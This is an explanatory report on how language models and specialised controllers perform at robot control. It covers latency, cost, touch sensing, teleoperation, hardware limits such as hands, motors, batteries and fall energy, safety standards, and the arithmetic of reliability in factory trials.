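GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. Every model completed the walking task each time. Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts at five other tasks, including loading a dishwasher. All the models together put only five dishes into the dishwasher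 in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

A model can improve with practice without being retrained if it can use a record of what went wrong. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), Astra failed to water a simulated plant on its first attempt and on a control attempt, then succeeded after receiving feedback, though this was a single success. *VICTR* (2026) found that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, and suggests that a record of its own attempts might be more useful to Astra. Memory within a single attempt also matters. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had access to its history, but in only two without it, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement.

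### Whether progress has sped up

Playground, a company that evaluates robot models for their developers, combines results from many tests into one rating. Its index works like the ratings of chess players. If one controller is rated *d* points above another, its odds of getting the higher score on the same test are

odds = 10^(*d*/400).

GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points above π0, the best controller of October 2024, which gives it 100-to-1 odds against π0. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) calculates that the leader's odds rose 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months.

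A controller can have high odds of winning without being much better than its rival. One that completed 12% of the tasks in every test would always beat one that completed 10%, so its odds would be enormous even though it was hardly better. The share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80% of the time is a more concrete measure. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months, so progress sped up by this measure too.

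But the new pace is based on very few releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within eight days of each other and together added 281 points. That raised the odds fivefold, accounting for most of the ninefold rise. Specialised robot controllers have stayed on the slower trend. Playground sells evaluations to the companies it ranks and has reason to make the field look exciting, but its conclusion fits XDOF's result and the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra on RoboDojo.

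### Delay

Language models are far too slow for much physical work. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robot safety, reports that Astra took about 285 times as long per decision as π0.5 on NVIDIA's 120 tasks, with a similar pattern in Artificial Analysis's arm tests. On Ember-0, the average wait for a new set of movements fell from 15 seconds with the September model to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the wait kept falling by a third every two months, it would reach a tenth of a second in about two years, but this projection is based on only one improvement.

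These delays added up to an average of 55 minutes of computation for Astra on RoboDojo, where the standard limits allow only 8 to 76 seconds of movement. Most simulations pause while the model computes. On a real Unitree G1, the SenseTime-led team found that computation took up about 90% of each run, and that one attempt at handling an object lasted more than an hour.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* had Astra control a robot in a simulated flat where time kept running while the model decided what to do. Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late and the egg was charred. In another run, Astra opened the fridge to put away the milk and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit. A faster model might well repeat the second failure, because it was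 a lapse of attention.

Ordinary software turns each target into joint commands fast enough, but the language model can't react in the middle of a movement, such as when the plate starts to slip. It can save time by planning several movements at once where that is safe. When the SenseTime-led team let Astra choose how many movements to send at once, from one to four, success on RoboDojo rose from 15.6% to 20% and the number of tokens fell by more than half.

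### Cost

On the hardest tasks in a RoboDojo test with real robots, the best language model succeeds in one of every ten attempts. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50 in tokens, so Playground estimates that a completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, most of it spent on failed attempts. Playground projects that the success rate will reach nine in ten in late 2027 if the recent pace continues, which would reduce the cost of a completed task to about $12.

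A person paid $24 an hour earns $1.20 in three minutes. At today's token prices, even an almost perfectly reliable robot would cost ten times as much as the worker, not counting the price of the robot itself. For language models to compete on cost at this kind of work, tokens must become much cheaper or the models must use far fewer of them.

Easier tasks cost less but take very long. Astra completes one set of simulated tasks more than 97% of the time, but each attempt lasts nearly an hour and uses about a million tokens, which cost roughly $1 by the SenseTime-led team's rule of thumb.

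### Contact and force

In the autumn of 2026, Astra's vision alone was not precise enough for handling plugs and puzzle pieces. When Zhou and colleagues asked Astra to estimate how far away objects were, its average errors in three examples ranged from 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres. Astra can correct such errors as the gripper gets closer, but a plug must line up to within a few millimetres. Zhou and colleagues also designed simulated tasks that were easy to understand but required the gripper to move and turn at the same time around obstacles. Astra completed 11.1% of them.

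Astra succeeds more often when it receives touch data. Zhou and colleagues varied the sensor data it received on five simulated tasks, including inserting an HDMI plug and putting a bottle on a shelf, with 20 attempts at each. With camera images alone, it succeeded in 14% of attempts. Adding images from touch sensors in the fingers raised this to 30%, and giving the measured forces as numbers in text raised it to 50%. When the numbers showed a sudden rise in force, Astra backed off, changed the angle and tried again.

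Language models evidently encode some information about force and can use it when force readings come in a form they handle well. This weakens the argument that a model trained on text cannot learn to control a grip because the skill depends on tacit knowledge. However, half the attempts failed, and a correction that comes seconds after contact is too late for anything fragile. A lack of feedback can also damage the robot. On one humanlike hand, the finger joints stalled under loads that Astra could not sense, and Astra stopped only when the hand reached 62 °C.

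Some of the difficulty comes from weak common sense about objects. In the RoboColiseum contest, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly as soon as someone told it to hold the handles.

The plug trials and the touch experiments used the September model. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded with tongs on a robot that had no sense of touch, and Playground finds that the leader's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. Precise contact was therefore a clear weakness in October, but it then improved faster than any other area.

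### Whether the models trained on robot data

If developers had quietly trained these models on robot recordings, the models' success would be weaker evidence that skill at computer work carries over to physical work. OpenAI could have done so, since 虎嗅网 reports that it rebuilt a humanoid lab in early 2025 and has been collecting large amounts of data there. Anthropic's robot testers, however, regard robot skill as a by-product of general ability that needs no special training.

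Playground looked for signs of such training by comparing 21 language models on robot control and on 13 programming tests. Models that program better usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most models released before October are close to the trend, but GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above it and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 above. Their general intelligence scores do not explain the difference. Playground believes that developers have begun to tune their models for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause.

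This pattern suggests that the two autumn jumps had different causes. The September model operated robots about as well as its programming skill would predict, which supports the view that this skill carried over. There was also little time to train it on RoboDojo, whose developers described the test only in July. The further gains in November look more like the result of deliberate training.

Deliberate training in robotics would weaken the claim that general intelligence produces robotics skill without such training, but not the claim that a general AI can learn robotics, since the same model also writes software and answers legal questions. It might even be the more encouraging explanation for anyone hoping for capable robots, because it would mean that a leading lab doubled the success rate on Ember-0 with a few weeks of work.

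### Directing specialised controllers or replacing them

Roboticists disagree about whether language models will take over the whole job. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could both reason and produce good movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will "just take over everything", because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is much too large to run on board. A robot that depended on a distant data centre would need a smaller onboard model in case the connection failed. An investor cited by 虎嗅网 had the impression that about a third of those at IROS, a large robotics conference held in late September, expected language models to solve everything eventually. The largest group expected a division of labour, and the rest thought language models would never master the physical world.

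The best evidence so far is for dividing the work between language models and specialised controllers. In the RoboColiseum contest in October, four leading language models beat specialised controllers at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a specialised controller at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. The SenseTime-led team then tested combinations of the two on RoboDojo, using a version of π0.5 that had trained on these tasks.

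| Who controls the robot | Success | Astra's tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 moves unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra checks every movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra checks four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra studies demonstrations and checks π0.5 | 54.2% | 19.3 |

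When Astra only gave orders and left the specialised controller to carry them out, the results were no better than with the controller alone. Results improved when Astra supervised the controller and could accept, change or reject each proposed movement before the robot made it. Supervision can also be cheaper than direct control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra used 45% fewer tokens over 50 RoboDojo trials when π0.5 assisted it. The best combination in the table used 19.3 million tokens per attempt and would cost about $36 per success.

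Nobody has yet shown a good alternative to a fast specialised controller for walking. On the Unitree G1, Astra sent a direction and speed to the manufacturer's software, which kept the robot upright.

A language model that directs a specialised controller is still AI doing a physical job, but whether robots need that separate controller affects how quickly they improve. If language models can replace specialised controllers, robots will improve whenever a new general model comes out, as they did twice in the autumn of 2026. The shortage of robot data will continue to slow progress if robots still need a fast controller trained on recorded movements. *VICTR* proposes a middle course, in which developers train small, fast models to imitate the large ones and run them on the robot itself.

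## What robot bodies still lack

Better AI is enough for physical work only where the robot's body is already good enough. Even a perfect controller could not lift a patient with motors that are too weak, or find a pulse with a fingertip that has no sensors. The best available test of a robot's body is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. If a skilled operator can do a task through the robot, its body is good enough for that task, but if the operator fails, it seems that better AI alone will not help.

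### Why a failed test proves less

A person operating a robot may fail at a task because the controls are poor, even though the robot's body is capable of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, tested a humanlike hand with 22 degrees of freedom. When software simply copied the operator's finger positions, the hand turned a block between its fingers in 27% of attempts and never used a hammer successfully. The researchers then trained a controller in simulation to handle the details of contact. The operator showed where the fingertips and the object should go, and the controller adjusted the fingers to get them there. The same hand then turned the block in 80% of attempts and used the hammer in 67%.

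Simpler improvements to the connection between operator and robot also help. In *HumDex* (2026), operators of a humanoid succeeded in 91.7% of attempts when they used a system that tracked their hands precisely, and in 74.6% when they used a headset that lost track of their fingers.

*RoboDyna* (2026) compares people and AI on tasks with moving objects, such as a ball rolling down a ramp. People who steered the robot's arms solved 50.2% of the episodes, while the best AI controller solved 14%, so much of the AI's shortfall lies in control. But the arms take time to move, and people did much better when they could act on the scene without them. On tasks that required predicting an object's path, people's success rate fell from 67% to 27% when they had to use the arms, so the arms and the connection to them also limit performance on fast work.

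### What people can do through a robot

The longest experience with remotely operated robots comes from places too dangerous for people. At JET, an experimental fusion reactor in England, operators used a two-armed robot with grippers to weld, cut screw threads and handle parts weighing up to 250 kg. *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?* (Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) analysed video of operators installing 50 wall tiles of about 10 kg each. The robot was capable of the job, but mishaps and repeated attempts took up 30% of the time. One tile needed only a small adjustment, yet finding and fixing the problem took 28 minutes. Operators can need up to 24 months of experience to become experts.

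In a test of nuclear work, Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues had people search for simulated radiation inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves (*Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*). People did significantly worse with a commercial robot arm than by hand, and the arm could have damaged the equipment inside.

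Robot bodies are already good enough for some very delicate surgery. In *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 patients who needed prostate or kidney surgery to a surgeon in the same hospital or one 1,000 to 2,800 km away. All the surgeons operated through a robot. The estimated success rate was 2 percentage points higher for the distant surgeons, with a plausible range from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. Distance did little or no harm. However, the trial didn't compare robots with human hands, and the robot was built specifically for surgery.

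Surgery is harder with a general-purpose robot body than with a specialised one. In a study published in July 2026, surgeons remotely controlled humanoid robots to perform two gallbladder removals in live animals, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. The robots needed adapters to hold the instruments and had to stop several times for recalibration, so the operations took much longer than with specialised machines.

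Several studies from 2026 each timed a task done both by hand and through a robot. For *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues took a Unitree G1 humanoid to a building site. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) used two robot arms and software that helped the operator avoid failures. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) tested a task done with an eye-surgery instrument.

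| Task | By hand | Through the robot | Success through the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a tool about 4 m to a bin | 4 s | 72 s | 20 of 20 |
| Roll paint over a sheet of paper | 47 s | 149 s | 16 of 20 |
| Pick up a pen | 7 s | 31 s | 40 of 40 |
| Move an eye-surgery instrument | 37 s | 111 s | – |

Operators usually succeeded but took 3 to 18 times as long. The robot's body causes only part of this delay. In the eye-surgery task, people moved the instrument along a shorter path than by hand, but at a quarter of the speed and in many small steps, and they got faster with practice. An AI might use the same machinery with less hesitation, so these times give only a lower bound on how fast robots can work.

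### Hands

The human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom. Some robot hands have as many as 27, according to Newman, so the number of joints no longer limits them.

Strength and lifetime are harder to match. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough force, robustness and lifetime for real industrial use (Brooks). The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Li and colleagues showed that a jointed hand can now use a hammer or a screwdriver in a laboratory, but a factory would need it to do so thousands of times a day for years.

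When the G1 robot painted with a roller, most of its failures came from a poor or unstable grip, even though its hands had five fingers and touch sensors. Clamping the roller to the arm would have avoided that problem, but the robot would then have needed a different attachment to carry the tool.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from the data that companies are collecting. His argument has four steps:

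1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers first converted the raw signals into a suitable form.
3. Nobody has an equivalent method for recording, storing and replaying touch.
4. Therefore, more video of people's hands will not be enough to teach robots human dexterity.

For the first step, he cites research showing that a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some measure pressure, some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others respond to the stretching of the skin. He also describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes four times as long.

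His clearest example of the second step is speech recognition. Before learning begins, software typically cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and divides each one into frequency bands. Engineers had developed much of this processing for telephone networks, where they had to know which parts of a signal a listener needs, but touch has no comparable history of engineering.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws from it. Without feeling in her fingertips, the woman was slow and clumsy, but she did light the match. She could still sense forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, though, which many robots cannot. But robots have inserted keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras, and a language model controlling a robot without touch sensors picked up bread with tongs. Cameras can evidently replace touch for more tasks than Brooks's argument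 suggests.

Cameras can't replace touch where the hand hides the object. When a reader pointed out that a woman born without touch lives independently and holds down a job, Brooks replied that she lacks the dexterity that factory work or nursing requires. His example was reaching into a bag and picking out the right object by feel. Finding a knife at the bottom of a sink full of soapy water is similar.

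*ViHaTeleop* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much touch helps. Nine people steered a robot hand with and without signals to their own fingers whenever the robot's fingers touched something. The signals raised success rates on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. The success rate for moving an egg rose 13.3 points and the task became 13% faster, but some tasks with several stages became slower. These gains are useful but modest, and the signals conveyed far less than human skin does.

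Robots don't have to copy human skin. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Clara Collier mentions the counter-argument that a robot could combine pressure sensors with infrared and other sensors, as driverless cars use laser scanners to make up for cameras' limits. Durability may be the harder problem. Newman reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, more than a person has, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

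### Motors and gears

Small electric motors turn fast but produce little turning force, or torque, so most robot joints need gears. A gear that slows the motor by a factor of *N* changes the joint in three ways, ignoring friction:

- torque at the joint = *N* × motor torque
- speed of the joint = motor speed / *N*
- inertia felt at the joint = *N*² × motor inertia

With a gear ratio of 100, the joint is 100 times stronger than the motor alone, but anything that pushes against the joint has to move 10,000 times the motor's inertia. The arm then barely yields when it bumps into a glass, and friction in the gears keeps small contact forces from reaching the motor. With a gear ratio of 10, the inertia is only 100 times the motor's, but the motor must be ten times as strong to produce the same torque at the joint, which usually makes it larger and heavier.

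Sangbae Kim's motors, which helped robots learn to walk, are designed to be sensitive to force. The current through the motor is nearly proportional to the force at the joint, so the motor doubles as a force sensor. This lets engineers leave out some dedicated sensors, as Scott Kuindersma explains in Quanta Magazine. But the motor measures only the force on the whole joint, so it can't show where on a fingertip an object is slipping.

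Pulkit Agrawal, a roboticist at MIT, says in the same article that robot bodies are still stiff and have high inertia compared with human ones. He compares handling objects with a robot body to moving a chair with a car, which works if the driver goes slowly enough. This helps explain why Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves fluidly on its own but much more slowly when it grips car parts.

Large robots are also weaker for their weight than small ones. If every length in a machine doubles, its strength grows roughly fourfold, with the cross-section of its parts, while its weight grows eightfold. Agility Robotics gives this as one reason large robots will always need gears. It prefers cycloidal gears for big joints such as knees, because their rolling contacts have low friction and withstand repeated impacts. The company thinks artificial muscles are still far away, but the roboticists who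 spoke to Quanta Magazine do not think robots will need them.

### Batteries, heat and wear

A kilogram of body fat stores about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, compared with about 0.25 for a kilogram of lithium-ion battery. Muscles turn only about a quarter of their fuel into movement, while electric motors turn most of their energy into movement, so the practical difference is closer to tenfold. But short running times are often tolerable. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for one still works 16 hours a day, and an arm bolted to a factory floor can run from the mains.

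Heat can stop a robot before its battery runs out. A motor needs current to produce torque, even to hold a weight still, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Holding twice the weight therefore produces about four times the heat. On the building site, the G1's motors overheated during long sessions, even though Ali Pour and colleagues had chosen tasks within its limits on weight and grip.

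Wear is probably a greater obstacle than running time. Timothy B. Lee contrasts a prototype that needs repair after a few days with a human body that can work for 10 to 30 years. A worn motor in a robot's elbow needs a mechanic because it can't heal like cut skin. Robots don't need to heal if their parts can be replaced indefinitely, but frequent repairs would make their work expensive.

### Why the parts are hard to combine

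The robotics professor Robert Riener said in HRI Podcast's *The New Humanoids* (2024) that robots had excellent cameras, motors, batteries and computers, but that nobody had connected them into one system that performed better than a person. Newman said in 2026 that some robot hands match a human hand on one measure, but that none comes close on flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability together.

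Improving one part of a robot hand often makes another worse. A hand with more joints needs more motors, gears and wiring in the same small space, so each part must be smaller and usually weaker. Stronger gears make the fingers less sensitive to force. Soft skin full of sensors grips well but wears out sooner than a metal finger.

Extra weight in the hand also affects the rest of the body. Adding one kilogram to a hand 70 cm from the shoulder increases the torque needed to hold the arm out straight by 1 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 7 newton-metres. The shoulder then needs a stronger motor, which uses more power and may need a bigger battery, and the legs have to carry the added weight. The human body avoids some of this because most of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm and pull on them through tendons. Robot hands can use cables in the same way, but cables stretch and wear.

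### Falling robots

A humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its legs, so it can fall whenever its controller makes a mistake or its power fails. The energy released in a fall is

*E* = *m* *g* *h*,

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. If every length grows by a factor *s*, then *m* grows by *s*³ and *h* by *s*, so *E* grows by *s*⁴.

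A robot 90 cm tall and weighing 10 kg would release about 44 joules in a fall that lowered its centre of mass by 45 cm. A robot of the same design at twice the height would weigh 80 kg and release about 706 joules, 16 times as much. Brooks gives a factor of eight for doubling the size, which includes the extra mass but not the longer drop. He adds that the motors increase the danger because they put a lot of energy into the legs to regain balance. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs can strike someone at high speed. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid.

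Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots. The humanoids in the gallbladder operations were 5 feet tall and weighed 60 pounds, so a fall would release only about 200 joules. But a robot that light would struggle to lift a patient.

Humanoids also fall less often than they used to. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that teams at RoboCup, a robot football competition, can now let their humanoids play without people following them. Rare falls may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a frail person leaning on a robot needs much stronger assurance that it won't fall.

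### What safety standards require

Standards for industrial robots, chiefly ISO 10218, allow robots to work behind a fence or in a closed cell that people can't enter while the robot is running. People may share the space if the robot stops before anyone can reach it, or if it limits its force so a collision won't injure them.

In simplified form, a robot that relies on stopping must keep a distance of at least

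*d* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b*.

Here *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time the robot takes to react, *t*ₛ the time it then takes to stop, and *b* its braking distance. If the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.4 seconds and 20 cm to stop, the distance is 1.1 metres. Real installations add a margin for measurement errors.

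Cutting the power is usually the safest response to a fault in a fixed arm. But a humanoid collapses without power, and one 1.8 metres tall can hit someone 1.8 metres away. Using that length as *b* raises the distance in the example to 2.7 metres, which is close to Brooks's three metres and doesn't allow for the time the robot takes to fall.

In a comment on Brooks's essay, a representative of Agility Robotics wrote that the standards need to expand to cover humanoids and that this work had begun. The company expected at the time to have a robot that could safely work beside people in industry within 24 months, and called that timeline conservative. Brooks advised readers not to expect one that soon. Until humanoids can safely work beside people, they can work in closed cells as other robots do, but they can't wash or dress someone that way because those tasks require touching the person.

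A wheeled robot can meet these requirements more easily. The PR2, an older research robot with arms and a wheeled base, weighs 200 kg and can travel at a metre a second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Heaphy Project*. At that speed it has 100 joules of kinetic energy, a seventh of what the 80 kg humanoid releases in a fall, and it stays upright if the power fails. It can still injure someone, so its developers had inexperienced remote operators practise in a locked, empty room before letting them clean the office.

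### Changing the work to suit the machine

Binder argues that "hardware is not the bottleneck" for robots. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than any human arm for over half a century. A programmer had to specify every movement because the arms could not see or think, and AI can remove that need.

His best example is the split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers that open and close by a cable, which some amputees use to farm and weld. The hook has no touch sensors and far fewer joints than a robot hand, so a capable mind can evidently do a lot with a simple tool. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to robots, because the wearer usually has another hand and feels through the cable how hard the hook is pulling.

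Binder also expects people to redesign tools and workplaces for machines, which has worked before. Veolia Nuclear Solutions' *A touch-sensitive remote manipulator system* advertises more than 2,000 tools adapted for its Dexter robot, whose operators can release a single drop from a pipette. At JET, engineers fitted parts with bolts that cannot fall out, guides for positioning and handles shaped for the gripper. Even Brooks, who disagrees with Binder about dexterity, describes how soft packaging for home deliveries developed alongside the suction cups that pick it up, which made packages easier for robots without fingers to handle.

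Designers can change the robot's body as well as the workplace. Biswas says that humanoids are rarely the right choice for a job today, because a wheeled base is stable and simpler to control. Wheels also let a robot carry a larger battery and heavier motors. But Newman notes that wheeled robots can't climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard. In the same AIhub discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggests that many different robots working together could match the range of tasks a person can do without any of them looking human.

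Redesign works best where the same task recurs often enough to justify the cost, as in a new factory. Lee's examples of work that is hard to redesign include crawling under a building to connect a cable and climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable. He also observes that a simple robot can often do 90% of a job if a person brings it the box of parts. This saves a lot of labour but still requires a person.

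### Which tasks each side is right about

Binder is largely right about factories, warehouses and mines, where owners can keep people out, bolt tools onto robot arms and choose parts that are easy to grip. People have done skilled work by remote control through simple grippers for decades, which supports his view. The main doubt is whether the machines can run long enough between repairs. His forecast of rapid industrial growth requires little more than robots that can work in these places, and he explicitly excludes doctors and babysitters from it.

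Brooks's argument is stronger for jobs that depend on feel or on close contact with people. Existing robot bodies are good enough to clear most of a kitchen, though slowly. Operators have steered two-armed robots with plain grippers through emptying a dishwasher, making coffee and folding laundry. Robots would have much more trouble feeling for that knife in the soapy water. Nursing is harder still, because a robot that helps a patient out of bed must be strong enough to support the patient's weight, sensitive enough not to bruise thin skin, and stable enough never to fall on the patient.

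## Reliability, speed and unfamiliar settings

A robot that can do a job once may still be useless to an employer who needs it done hundreds of times a day. In April 2026 Siemens and the British start-up Humanoid announced a trial of a wheeled humanoid at a Siemens electronics factory in Germany. According to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026), the robot moved 60 crates an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. A rate of exactly 90% would mean one failed move every ten minutes on average.

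### How small errors add up

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then

*P* = *p*ⁿ.

Clearing a kitchen might take 50 steps, such as picking up a plate, scraping it and putting it in the rack. A robot that gets 99% of steps right would finish about 61% of kitchens, and one that gets 99.9% right would finish about 95%. To finish 99 kitchens in 100, a robot would need a success rate of 99.98% per step, or one failure in 5,000 steps.

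Real failures are rarely independent. A robot that fails only with wine glasses will clear every kitchen that has none, so the formula underestimates its success rate in those kitchens. If one slip makes the next more likely, the formula overestimates the success rate.

It also assumes that the robot never corrects a mistake. If the robot notices and repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, the chance that a step comes right in the end is

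*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*),

and the job succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. A robot with 99% success per step that repairs nine in ten of its failures reaches 99.9%, so it finishes 95% of kitchens instead of 61%. Retrying can rescue even a clumsy robot. One that succeeds 90% of the time would finish about one kitchen in 200 if it had a single try at each step, but with three tries it also reaches 99.9%.

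Retrying works only if the robot detects the failure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that checks whether a step has succeeded and suggests corrections. In tests of finding the right moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3% accurate, and its timing was off by just under a second on average. That error is small enough for noticing a towel on the floor, but it may be too large for stopping before a cup overflows.

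For a retry to work, the task must also still be possible after the failure, and the robot must do something different the next time. A robot can't retry picking up a glass it has broken, and one that can't see clear glass will miss it three times in a row. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao says people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently.

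### How often somebody has to step in

For an employer, the time between failures is often more informative than the success rate. A robot that makes *k* attempts an hour fails *k*(1 − *p*) times an hour. At 120 picks an hour, the figures are:

| Success per pick | Average time between failures | Failures in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 minutes | 96 |
| 96% | 12.5 minutes | 38 |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 10 |
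| 99.9% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 |
| 99.99% | 83 hours | 0.1 |

If each failure takes two minutes to fix, one full-time helper could look after at most 6 robots with a 96% success rate, 25 at 99% or 250 at 99.9%. The real numbers would be lower, because two robots sometimes fail at once. On these assumptions, even robots with a 96% success rate could save labour, but only if the helper knows when one has failed. A dropped part is easy to see, but a wrong part in the right tray may go unnoticed until it reaches the assembly line.

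### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz, announced in November 2026, in which Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 sorted loose metal brackets on production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took the brackets from a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It ran DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 and had a success rate of 96%.

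At 120 picks an hour, that would mean 38 failures in an eight-hour shift, or about one every 13 minutes. Somebody would have to check the containers, which would use up some of the labour the robot saved.

凤凰网 points out that DeepMind did not publish the length of the task, the number of attempts or the pace of the line, so the true number of failures could be quite different. If a success meant filling a whole tray of ten brackets correctly, the robot would have placed each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time and failed only four times a shift. If the robot made only 25 attempts and succeeded in 24, it would also score 96%, but its long-run success rate could easily be as low as 80%.

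智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) cites Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. That is encouraging, since many robots do much worse outside the laboratory. But the model had a few weeks of extra training first, and its 96% success rate was only for sorting brackets. In DeepMind's other tests, the same model served pastries with tongs in every attempt, took down a hanging mug in 75% of attempts, swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% and folded trousers in 40%.

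### Fourteen tasks, graded

Epoch AI's February 2026 assessment covers much more varied work. Rivière and Denain graded robots' performance on 14 tasks using a five-level scale. For each task they considered whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, but excluded robots that followed a script or were controlled by a human operator. They judged reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and whether the robot could cope with new places and objects.

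| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have the individual skills, but with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
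| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots work commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, moving about underwater |

The grades partly reflect how strictly Rivière and Denain defined each task. A cooking robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, while a laundry robot is allowed to take ten times as long as a person.

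Even so, robots are clearly better at navigating than at handling objects, because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but it can't grasp a glass if its hand is 10 centimetres out of place. This is why robots inspect pipelines at sea, where nobody has prepared the surroundings for them, yet struggle with a sink full of dishes.

Warehouse picking requires contact with objects, but the owner can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan is an arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip to anything from a book to a bag of sweets. It works in an area without people, barely moves, and calls for help on the rare occasions it can't handle an item. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and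 possibly 99.9%. At 120 picks an hour, a 99% reliable robot would fail every 50 minutes on average, and a 99.9% reliable one about once a shift.

Cooking and furniture assembly lack these advantages. A cook can't undo a burnt sauce, and every kitchen is different. In the best attempt at furniture assembly that Rivière and Denain found, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person put in all the screws, and the last plank had special handles.

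Unfamiliar situations can cause most of a robot's failures even when they are rare. Suppose a robot fails once in a thousand attempts in familiar situations and half the time in unfamiliar ones. If 5% of situations are unfamiliar, it fails in 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6% of attempts, and more than nine-tenths of these failures happen in unfamiliar situations. More practice in familiar situations would hardly reduce the failure rate. The owner could standardise the surroundings, or have the robot recognise what it can't do and ask for help, and Amazon does both.

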